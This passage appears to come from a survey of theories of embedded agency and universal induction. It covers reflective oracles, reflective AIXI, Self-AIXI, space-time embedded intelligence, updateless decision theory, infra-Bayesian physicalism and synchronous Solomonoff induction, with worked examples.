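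A reflective oracle cannot replace a halting oracle. To find out whether a program halts, one might build a machine that runs the program and outputs 1 if it stops, then ask the oracle whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If the program halts, the oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 1. But if the program never halts, the machine outputs nothing, and the oracle may still answer yes. Leike and colleagues prove that no other question reliably avoids this problem.

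### Learning part of a pattern

Because the reflective predictor is in its own hypothesis class, other hypotheses can use its forecasts as parts. Kusum uses this to show that the predictor learns rules that cover only part of the data. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that the ordinary Solomonoff prior $M$ can fail to learn this rule, much as joint AIXI can fail to learn that its reward copies its action. Solomonoff's rescaled prior does learn the rule.

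Kusum's proof compares the reflective predictor $\xi$ with a hypothesis that copies $\xi$'s forecasts for the odd bits and predicts that each even bit repeats the bit before it. This hypothesis is in the class because a machine with the oracle can compute the forecasts it copies. Both predictors lose the same amount on the odd bits, and the hypothesis loses nothing on the even bits, so $\xi$'s regret relative to the hypothesis is exactly $\xi$'s loss on the even bits. If the hypothesis has a weight of $2^{-100}$, that loss totals at most 100 bits, whatever the odd bits are.

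The same method works for rules that involve chance or only restrict the probabilities. Suppose a rule puts the probability of a 1 between 0.6 and 0.8 after certain strings and doesn't restrict it after others. If the true source obeys the rule, the forecasts after those strings approach that range with probability 1, even if the source is not in the class. This weakens the assumption of realizability, because the predictor can learn a computable regularity without a complete hypothesis about the world.

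Kusum also proves that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence, even one that no hypothesis in the class describes. For example, if the predictor gives rain a probability of about 70% on infinitely many days, it will rain on about 70% of those days in the long run. (The precise theorem gives less weight to forecasts near the edges of the range around 70%.) If the frequency stayed too high or too low, a hypothesis that corrected the forecasts in that range would outperform the predictor by an unbounded margin, which dominance rules out. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, because a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is also calibrated.

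Her last theorem shows that the class contains a dominant predictor whose forecasts suffice to compute every hypothesis in the class and nothing outside it. She constructs this predictor by encoding the hypotheses in its forecasts for strings of ones followed by a zero. Any sequence begins with at most one of these strings, so the encoding changes at most one forecast along it. Whether $\xi$ itself has this property is open.

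### Agents that learn about each other

A Bayesian player who doesn't know an opponent's strategy needs a prior over strategies. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if they choose best responses to their beliefs and those beliefs give the opponents' actual strategies positive probability. They called this probability a grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet because the best response to a set of possible strategies is often a strategy outside the set.

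Leike and colleagues give an example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect for ever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in this set, so each player's beliefs can include the other's actual strategy. But if the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that always contains the best responses to beliefs about its members.

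The strategies that machines with a common reflective oracle can carry out form such a set. An agent in this theory also avoids the problem of exact ties, which makes AIXI's choices harder to compute. To choose between actions $a$ and $b$, with expected values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ between 0 and 1, it constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(a) - V(b) + 1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the oracle must answer yes, so the agent takes action $a$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal. An agent that chooses in this way from the reflective mixture of environments is called reflective AIXI. Since a machine with the oracle can carry out its whole strategy, its hypotheses can include environments that contain other reflective AIXIs.

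Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, think the 2016 paper neither correctly stated nor proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem. They supply the missing proof for repeated games with known, computable rewards. If every player starts with the reflective mixture over the others' strategies, play almost certainly gets close to an approximate Nash equilibrium and stays close. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time, although the definition of a Bayesian player doesn't require randomising.

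Several earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can meet a certain list of conditions in games such as matching pennies. One condition, purity, roughly requires that for every randomising strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising one might have taken. The reflective set violates purity. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle for the $t$-th machine's action and then does the opposite. Every deterministic machine therefore differs from this strategy at some step.

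Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games in which a small random real number changes each reward. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players almost never randomise, and in matching pennies they cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory does not allow rewards to change by arbitrary real numbers. Within the class, the oracle can choose how to complete machines that don't halt, and so adjust the players' beliefs until the two actions have exactly equal expected rewards. This answers the objection, but it shows how much the result depends on the oracle.

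Convergence can fail if the players don't know what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies wants the coins to match and keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the other always chooses heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always choosing heads. But both players assign a high prior probability to never being rewarded again if they change their pattern. Neither tries a change, so their beliefs about untested actions stay wrong even though each prior contains a grain of truth.

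Thompson sampling solves this by making agents explore. An agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents in a computable game do this, the probability that each is within any given margin of its best response approaches 1. The theorem does not cover situations that never arise in play. Wyeth and colleagues add that it requires computable prior weights that sum to 1, which Solomonoff's weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ do not satisfy.

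### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective AIXI is uncertain about other agents but plans its own future actions as AIXI does, by searching for the best ones. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own future actions instead of searching for them. It has one mixture over environments and another over strategies that it might be following. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as the second mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

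Suppose an agent can either study for an exam or do something else worth 0.7. Studying reduces its reward by 0.1, but it earns a reward of 1 if it studies and then sits the exam. AIXI calculates the value of studying as if it will then take the best action, which is to sit the exam, so it values studying at 0.9 and studies. If Self-AIXI predicts only a 60% chance that it would sit the exam, it values studying at 0.5 and does something else.

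Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but they assumed that Self-AIXI's own strategy is among the strategies it considers. Wyeth and colleagues point out that Catt's group never constructed a set of strategies with this property, and they construct one using reflective oracles. The argument also requires the agent to behave reasonably in situations it does not normally reach, and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown this for any set of strategies and environments. The exam example suggests why such a condition may be needed. An agent that never studies gets no evidence about whether it would have sat the exam, so it could stay pessimistic for ever.

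*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes adding exploration. With a small probability $\tau$, the agent chooses an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimate. With four actions and $\tau = 0.1$, it takes the highest-rated action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. The paper sketches a proof that this version comes within a chosen margin of optimal behaviour in the long run, without Catt and colleagues' extra assumptions. However, the random actions could be disastrous in a world where one mistake is fatal.

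Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two in the "universes" of their theory, embedded universal predictive intelligence. In a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy, each might receive a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Under their theory, if the agent puts nearly all its weight on universes in which the two always act alike, it expects about 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent in the original theory of Fallenstein and colleagues would defect, because it considers only what its action causes, and its action does not cause the copy's.

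The theory's convergence guarantee requires a hypothesis that includes the agent itself, which raises another grain-of-truth problem. Meulemans and colleagues show that this problem can be solved with reflective oracles or with their own variant, the reflective universal inductor.

### What the solution assumes

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness, mainly because some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means an algorithm can approximate the agent's choices with estimates that eventually settle. Nobody has proved this for exact AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter still consider reflective AIXI's need for unlimited computation a serious limitation, and think it unclear how the theory applies to an agent that improves its own reasoning. The algorithm for approximating the oracle is also unusable in practice. At stage 10, there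 are 1,025 possible answers to each of ten questions, or about $10^{30}$ combinations, though the search need not try them all.

The theory also depends on which oracle the reasoners use. Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. It is consistent for the oracle to always answer yes, to always answer no, or to give each answer half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that each Nash equilibrium of the games they study corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers must both keep left or both keep right, the oracle determines which side they choose. A shared oracle therefore gives the players a convention they would otherwise have to learn or agree on. Drivers who consulted different oracles could collide even if each was certain what the other would do.

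Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They find this assumption more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

The choice of oracle affects a predictor more than the choice of reference machine does, because Solomonoff priors for different machines dominate each other, while priors for different oracles may not. If a sequence defeats one reflective predictor at every step, that predictor gives it probability zero. But Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, so another reflective predictor gives the sequence positive probability and learns it. Neth's argument about polarisation therefore applies to the exact theory as well as to computable approximations.

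The theory of reflective oracles shows that an ideal predictor can consistently be part of the world it predicts, but only if that world also contains something as powerful as the predictor's oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that a machine with the agent's own oracle can compute the laws of physics. In such a world, a device could run the reflective predictor exactly, and the predictor could have a correct hypothesis about that device. If physics is computable in the ordinary sense, the predictor's forecasts still converge, because its class includes all computable sources, but no physical device could compute them exactly.

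Reflective AIXI does not solve the problem of damage to its hardware. Fallenstein and colleagues hoped their oracle would help in studying agents whose hardware is part of the environment, but their agent still evaluates an action by calculating what would happen if its output signal were replaced with that action, regardless of what its circuits would have sent. The agents in the 2016 theory interact with the world only through actions and percepts. Reflective AIXI can therefore have a correct hypothesis about its own computer and still, like AIXI, plan as if it will choose well after an anvil has hit it. Self-AIXI could learn to expect bad choices after a blow if its history included such choices. But its convergence results assume that its actions always come from its own strategy, and damage from an anvil would violate that assumption.

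## Can the hypotheses describe a physical world with the predictor in it?

Reflective oracles allow a predictor to include itself among its hypotheses, but those hypotheses still describe a stream of inputs. Researchers working on what Bensinger and others call naturalized induction, as opposed to the Cartesian kind, want to start with hypotheses about a physical world and add rules for finding the reasoner inside it. Such a theory would replace Solomonoff's prior over input streams with a prior over possible worlds, and the reasoner's place in each world would determine what it should expect to observe.

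Some of the Solomonoff predictor's programs simulate a universe, then use a rule to find the camera in it and read off the camera's data. The theory allows any such rule that a program can carry out. A naturalized theory would instead have a general account of which physical processes count as the reasoner, and would apply that account to every world.

### Stating the problem

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks what a precise statement of the problem would have to contain. Solomonoff's problem consists of a set of possible sources (all Turing machines), a score (log loss), and a weight for each source that favours short programs. Soares thinks nobody knows the corresponding parts for an embedded reasoner.

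Almost no Turing machine contains the predictor, so it would be strange to test the predictor on all of them. One could test it only on the machines that "embed" it, but attempts to define embedding have had problems. The set of possible worlds must also include the real one. Current physics seems computable to any finite precision, but physicists once wrongly thought the world was Newtonian, and Soares wants an ideal reasoner to be able to handle similar surprises.

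Log loss is a sensible score for a predictor that cannot affect what it sees. An embedded reasoner can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and it is unclear whether either should improve its score. A robot that painted over its lens and predicted black pixels forever would have almost no loss but would have learned nothing. The weights on the hypotheses should presumably favour simple worlds, but simplicity may be difficult to measure without first deciding what a possible world is.

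Soares also describes a game that AIXI's framework cannot represent. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or it can take all ten by entering a code that requires an enormous calculation to find. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent's computer, and the box destroys the prizes if the computer gets too hot. Two agents could enter the same correct code and receive different rewards because one found it with less calculation. In AIXI's framework, rewards can depend on the agent's actions but not on how the agent calculated those actions.

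Limiting the predictor's computation does not let it simulate a world that contains it. A predictor that, like AIXItl, limits its programs to $t$ steps per symbol takes more than $t$ steps itself, and so does simulating any world that contains it. Soares concludes that this predictor would assign zero probability to its own existence. This holds for hypotheses that simulate the whole world step by step, but a cruder program could stay within the limit and still predict the camera's data well. An embedded reasoner still has to form beliefs about a world it cannot simulate, and Soares expected this to require a theory of logical uncertainty. Logical induction appeared the following year, but it has no rule for finding the reasoner in a physical world.

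### An agent as bits on the environment's tape

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. It first lets the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, while a separate machine still runs the agent's calculations. It then removes the separate machine, so that the environment computes the agent as it computes everything else.

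The environment is now like a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. Programmers write an initial string $\pi_1$ of at most $l$ bits on that tape, and the environment does the rest. Let $\pi_t$ be what the tape holds at time $t$, let $\rho$ be a probability distribution over how the contents develop, let $u$ be the utility of a history of contents, and let $\gamma_t$ be the weight given to time $t$. The value of a history is

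$$V(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1 \ldots \pi_{t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_t) + V(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_t)\big]$$

and the best agent is the initial string with the highest value. There are no separate actions or percepts in this formula, and it needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much the agent can compute.

One of their illustrations uses Conway's Game of Life. If $l$ is 10,000, the programmers can fill in a 100-by-100 square of cells. They mark part of the pattern as the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it might need to detect gliders and avoid them. An anvil poses no special problem, since it is just another part of the environment that can change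 the agent's bits. The heat from a calculation could also be part of the environment.

Orseau and Ring point out that once an environment can contain the agent's code, no agent can do as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no guarantee like the Solomonoff predictor's regret bound is possible without restricting the environments.

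The formula also leaves out most of what a theory of induction should supply. Orseau and Ring suggest that $\rho$ could be a universal distribution adjusted to include whatever people know about the world. Soares objects that $\rho$ must then already describe our beliefs about the environment, so the theory explains little about how to form them. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of embeddedness but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The Game of Life example supports their doubt. If no gliders ever arrive and the heart is a stable pattern, a heart surrounded by empty cells gets the highest possible score without predicting anything.

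Embedding also complicates an agent's reasoning about its own future. Fallenstein and Soares studied agents in this setting that can modify themselves and that treat their later versions as ordinary parts of the world. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises one result, that a naive approach can let such an agent put off an important task for ever.

### Does updateless decision theory make bridge hypotheses unnecessary?

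Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thinks that a reasoner may not need special hypotheses to connect its experiences with the physical world. An ordinary agent updates its beliefs on what it observes and then chooses an action. An updateless agent instead chooses a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, and evaluates the rule by its consequences in all the universes the agent cares about.

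In an online discussion of Bensinger's work, Dai pointed out that mathematical facts have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no computer searching for positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n > 2$ will ever find any. What an algorithm outputs on a given input is also a mathematical fact, and it has consequences wherever a physical system runs that algorithm. An agent can therefore ask what would happen in each universe if its algorithm gave a certain output. It may be unsure whether some physical system runs its algorithm, but it may also be unsure whether a certain computer is really searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem. Anyone who uses mathematics to predict physical systems has to handle this kind of uncertainty, so Dai concluded that agents and their experiences need no special treatment.

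According to a reply in the same discussion, the theory may solve part of the problem. But its equation still chooses among rules that map sensory inputs to actions, so it assumes fixed inputs and outputs. It also relies on a component that nobody has built, which would work out the consequences of mathematical facts. The theory does not supply a prior over universes or a method for recognising the agent's algorithm in a universe, and does not explain how to reason about a world without simulating its atoms.

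Dai argues convincingly that the connection between a mind and its body is an instance of the connection between any algorithm and a machine that runs it. But this general connection is hard to define. With a long enough translation table, one could interpret the changing states of a rock as any calculation, so a theory of naturalized induction needs to explain why the rock is not running the reasoner's algorithm.

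### Which computations does the universe run?

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose a test for whether a universe runs a given computation. Their agent uses the test to look for its own source code in each possible universe. If the code is running somewhere and receiving certain inputs, the agent should expect those inputs.

One of their motives is that Solomonoff's prior measures simplicity from the predictor's point of view. Kosoy gives an example in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Someone throws a towel over a camera, and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. To a physicist this is absurd, because the laws would have to single out one camera. But a Solomonoff program has already used perhaps 300 bits to find the camera, so adding an exception for black pixels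 might take only 20 more. In a prior over physical worlds, the exception would take the full 320. A probability of $2^{-20}$ is still small, so the exception does little harm to the predictions. The example is therefore better evidence that the theory measures simplicity in the wrong terms than that it forecasts badly.

Kosoy also argues that a Cartesian agent cannot reason about evolution or anything else that happened before it existed. This is too strong, because a program that simulates the universe from the beginning includes those events. But she and Appel have a good answer to the argument that a long bridge rule can do only limited harm. A predictor loses at most one bit for each bit of the rule, but an agent can lose much more. If it earns a reward only by entering a six-digit password, the password adds just 20 bits to a hypothesis, yet the agent needs about 500,000 attempts on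 average to find it.

**Sets of distributions.** The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The agent values each option at the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives it. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on heads is then worth 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.4. The agent can expect at least these amounts if the true probability is anywhere in that range. Averaging the distributions with equal weight would value the heads bet at 0.45, which is too high if the true probability is below 0.45. Kosoy thinks naturalized induction requires such sets because an agent cannot fully describe a world larger than itself, so its hypotheses never include an exact description of the world.

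**The bridge transform.** A physicalist hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, which the agent may not have had time to calculate. The bridge transform is the mathematical operation that determines which of those programs the universe runs. In an example adapted from Kosoy, an agent might find itself in a red room or a green one. Let $P_{\text{red}}$ be the program that computes what the agent does on seeing a red room, and let $P_{\text{green}}$ be the corresponding program for a green room. Each outputs "left" or "right", and the agent has not yet worked out which. According to one hypothesis, the world contains a single robot that moves in whichever direction $P_{\text{red}}$ outputs. Suppose both programs in fact output "left", so the robot moves left.

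| Output of $P_{\text{red}}$ | Output of $P_{\text{green}}$ | Could the robot still have moved left? |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | Yes |
| left | right | Yes |
| right | left | No |
| right | right | No |

The transform searches for sets of rows that include the true row, which is the first, and contain no "No". The largest such set is the first two rows. In both, $P_{\text{red}}$ outputs "left", while $P_{\text{green}}$ may output either direction, so the robot's movement depends on $P_{\text{red}}$ alone. The universe therefore runs $P_{\text{red}}$ and need not run $P_{\text{green}}$. An agent that accepts this hypothesis should expect to see a red room, and seeing a green one would be evidence against it.

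The test correctly concludes that the rock is not running the program. The rock would be in the same state whatever the program's output was, so every row would have a "Yes". In this small example, the hypothesis stipulates that the robot follows $P_{\text{red}}$. In a realistic one, that connection would have to follow from the laws of physics and the arrangement of the robot's circuits.

The test would not work with ordinary probabilities. If the agent were already certain that $P_{\text{green}}$ outputs "left", the second row would change to "No", and the largest set would fix the outputs of both programs, as if the universe ran both. Kosoy compares this to asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2. Because we already know the answer, any state of the universe is consistent only with 4. She says that under ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform more or less implies that all programs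 are always running.

The first row on its own also passes the test, because a smaller set has fewer rows to check. The transform can therefore show that the universe runs $P_{\text{red}}$, but not that it doesn't run $P_{\text{green}}$. Kosoy and Appel require the agent's preferences to be monotonic, meaning that running more computations never makes a universe worse. An agent that assumes the worst then assumes that the universe runs only the computations it must. If the agent disliked some computation, the worst case would include that computation even where nothing in the universe depended on its output.

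Kosoy acknowledges that the principle has strange consequences. The destruction of the whole universe is always the worst possible outcome, and adding another world can never make things worse. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, nothing is worse than death. A commenter objects that people can easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy replies that she doesn't know how to model such people. She considers this the strongest objection to the theory, and says that every solution she knows of also has an odd philosophical implication.

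The difficulty about preferences matters even to someone interested only in prediction, because the transform leaves open whether the universe runs $P_{\text{green}}$, and settling how the agent should treat that possibility takes an assumption about preferences. Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives a more precise account than its rivals of where a reasoner is in a world, but it is unfinished as a theory of induction because it does not yet determine which worlds the reasoner should consider probable. Kosoy describes finding the right prior for general intelligence as a big open problem.

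### Bennett's objection to software

The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the mistake is to treat a mind as software. What a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, just as the Solomonoff prior depends on the reference machine. So a claim that a program is intelligent is incomplete until someone specifies the interpreter. Bennett calls the separation of software from the world that runs it "computational dualism", with software in place of Descartes's mind and hardware in place of the body.

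His alternative draws on enactivism, the view that thinking is something a body does in its surroundings rather than a process in an inner model. He begins with the possible states of the environment and describes a system as part of it, by its behaviour. The system's body determines the limited vocabulary of facts it can distinguish. He recommends choosing the "weakest" hypothesis that fits the system's experience, meaning the one compatible with the most behaviour, rather than the one with the shortest description. He proves that no other rule of this kind is better overall if all tasks are equally likely.

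This removes the reference machine from the definition of a good hypothesis, but which hypothesis is weakest still depends on the vocabulary. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is also a substantive claim about the world, and someone who doubts that shorter programs are more likely to describe the world has no obvious reason to be more confident in it.

### A shared clock

A much smaller change to Solomonoff's set-up is to let the predictor and its environment share a clock. Zimmermann and Cremers (2012), in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, argue that this would make universal induction computable. In the usual set-up, each side waits while the other calculates. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, add that an agent then cannot tell whether its latest percept took a second or a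 billion years to produce. The predictor therefore cannot tell when to discard a program that has stopped producing output.

Zimmermann and Cremers call a sequence synchronous if some program prints its first $n$ symbols in at most $cn$ steps, for some constant $c$. A source that runs at a fixed speed and produces one symbol per clock tick generates such a sequence. After $n$ symbols, the predictor can run every program of up to $n$ bits for up to $n^2$ steps. It does not need to know $c$, because $n^2$ is at least $cn$ once $n$ reaches $c$. It discards programs that print a wrong symbol and suspends those that run out of time. A suspended program can return later with half its weight. If the right program takes 1,000 steps per symbol, it stays within the limit from the 1,000th symbol onwards, and the forecasts converge to the truth.

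All of this is computable, so Putnam's argument still yields a computable sequence that defeats the predictor. But that sequence is not synchronous. A source that contradicts every forecast must first calculate each one, which can take about $6 \times 10^{18}$ steps after 50 symbols, a number that more than doubles with each further symbol. No faster program can print the sequence at a fixed rate, because the predictor would then learn it.

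The same method works without a shared clock if the predictor can prove limits on running time. The predictor searches for functions it can prove give an answer for every input, and uses the fastest-growing ones found so far in place of $n^2$. Zimmermann and Cremers prove that the predictor learns any sequence generated by a program for which its axioms establish such a limit. Stronger axioms let it learn more sequences, but no computable choice of axioms covers every computable sequence.

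They also suggest making any computable source synchronous by marking the passing of time in the data. The source prints 00 whenever a moment passes without output, and 10 or 11 when it produces a 0 or a 1. A predictor that sees these signals can learn sequences whose symbols take longer and longer to compute. It can even learn a source designed to contradict its forecasts, because the source has to keep printing 00 while it calculates a forecast. By the time it finishes, the data are longer and that forecast is out of date.

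Without such signals, the restriction excludes every source that needs ever more time per symbol and has no quicker equivalent, and these sources are the hardest to predict. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) concludes that limiting the time a source may take for each symbol would make the problem trivial. Zimmermann and Cremers think synchrony is a reasonable assumption unless the environment is malicious, which in effect treats the excluded sources as unnatural.

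A more serious problem is that their predictor is not itself bound by the clock. The number of programs it may have to run doubles with each symbol, so a computer of fixed speed would soon fall far behind. Zimmermann and Cremers leave efficiency to future research, but more efficient programming cannot fully solve this problem. If a predictor used a fixed number of steps per forecast, Putnam's construction would build from it a source that needed only a few more steps per symbol. That source would satisfy the restriction, and the predictor would never learn its sequence. Universal induction is therefore computable in a synchronous world only for a predictor that has more time than the clock allows, and in that respect the predictor is still outside the world.

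Zimmermann and colleagues' later framework does account for the time an agent spends thinking. The agent and the environment are both machines with finitely many states, and the environment keeps running while the agent thinks. An agent's shortfall in an environment is how much less it scores there than the best available agent, and a Gödel agent is defined as one whose worst shortfall is as small as possible. Any finite collection of agents contains at least one Gödel agent, so the standard can be met. However, it depends on which agents and environments the theorist has included.
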